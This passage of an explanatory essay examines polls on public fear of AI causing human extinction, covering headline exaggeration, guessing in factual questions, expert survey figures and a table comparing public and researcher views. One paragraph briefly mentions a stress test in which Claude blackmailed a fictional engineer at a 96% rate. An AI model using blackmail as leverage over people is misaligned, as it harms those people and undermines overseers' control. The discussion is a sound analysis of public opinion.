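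Pollsters sometimes start the exaggeration, as university press offices do. Quinnipiac asked people whether they were concerned, but its release quotes Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, as saying the results show a theme of "fear". A journalist who put "fear" in a headline about the poll would be repeating the release.

The headline of Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, understates how likely these voters think extinction is. The magazine The Argument ran the poll behind it among 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, and 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, which is a stronger belief than thinking AI "could" end humanity.

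The poll asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A voter who named the cost of living and healthcare might still care a great deal about extinction, so "don't care" overstates their indifference. Even so, it is striking that voters who think extinction is likely named AI hardly more often than other voters did. If 27% think extinction is likely and 25% think so but did not name AI, then only about 2% think so and named it. That is roughly one in 14 of those who think extinction is likely, compared with one in 18 of everyone else. Either many of the voters who called extinction likely did not mean it very seriously, or they see no point in voting on it.

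### Whether people know what the tests were

People can worry about AI without being misinformed, so a pollster who wants to measure misunderstanding would also have to ask factual questions, such as whether the engineer Claude blackmailed was real or whether the 96% blackmail rate describes how the model behaves with ordinary users.

The survey should also include real incidents, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Otherwise someone who assumes every alarming AI story is made up would get a perfect score.

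Guessing would inflate the results. Suppose 60% of people correctly answer that the engineer was fictional, and that those who don't know choose "real" or "fictional" at random. If *k* is the percentage who actually know, then

*k* + (100 − *k*) ÷ 2 = 60, so *k* = 20

Only a fifth of the public would know the answer, but a headline stating that most people got it right would still be true. Adding a "don't know" option would reduce the problem.

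Even if people who mistake a stress test for a real event are more worried than others, that would not prove that the mistake caused the worry. People who are already frightened may be more likely to believe that the engineer was real. A better study would tell a random half of those who got it wrong how the test worked, then ask both halves how worried they are. If the corrected half were less worried than the other half, some of the worry came from the mistake; otherwise, it must have other causes.

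A 2023 YouGov survey gives some reason to doubt that worry about AI comes mainly from unfamiliarity with it. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users may differ from non-users in age or politics, and using a chatbot doesn't teach people how a stress test works. But if using AI reliably calmed people down, frequent users should have been less concerned than non-users.

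### Public and expert estimates

The figure usually cited for expert opinion comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 of them answered a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

The gap between the two numbers shows how much the researchers disagreed. Half of them answered 5% or less, so that half can have averaged at most 5%. For the overall average to reach 16.2%, the other half must have averaged at least

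2 × 16.2% − 5% = 27.4%

A reporter who writes that "experts put the risk at 5%" leaves out a large group of experts who think the risk is several times higher and others who think it is close to zero.

To compare researchers with the public, it helps to ask how someone who agrees with the median researcher would answer a pollster.

| Poll | Question | Public | Natural answer for someone who puts the chance at 5% |
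|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned | Concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% at least somewhat likely | Probably not very likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely | No |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 70% agreed | Yes |

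Kestin and Soares cite the last of these polls, which took its wording from a statement signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The argument that the public is misled depends on the two middle rows. A 5% chance is not likely in any ordinary sense, so people who say extinction is likely disagree with the typical researcher. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that alarming coverage could have contributed, although reading five headlines once had only a small effect. Some critics think the whole subject gets too much attention. *Nature* complained in a 2023 editorial about "fearmongering narratives" and asked people to discuss the actual risks of AI instead.

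The top and bottom rows support the opposite view, that the public's opinions roughly match those of a divided profession. People can be concerned about a disaster without thinking it probable, and few would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* editorial, similarly argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously.

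The public does not seem fixated on AI turning against humanity. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. In YouGov's March survey, 84% of people were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, twice as many as were concerned about it ending the human race. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe.

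The comparison with researchers is rough. The survey of researchers dates from 2023 and the public's answers mostly from 2025 and 2026, after AI had improved greatly, so some of the gap could reflect newer evidence. People who chose a career in AI may also be inclined to think it safe.

Experts disagree about what the public gets wrong about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another thought the more pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and a third said that current methods will not lead to general AI. A newspaper reader who accurately absorbed one of these views would look misinformed to the other two experts.

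On the present evidence, concern about extinction from AI is not a sign that someone has misunderstood the research. But the 27% of voters who said extinction was likely put the risk well above the typical researcher's estimate. No pollster has asked them whether they got the idea from a misleading story or from an accurate report of what someone like Evan Hubinger thinks.
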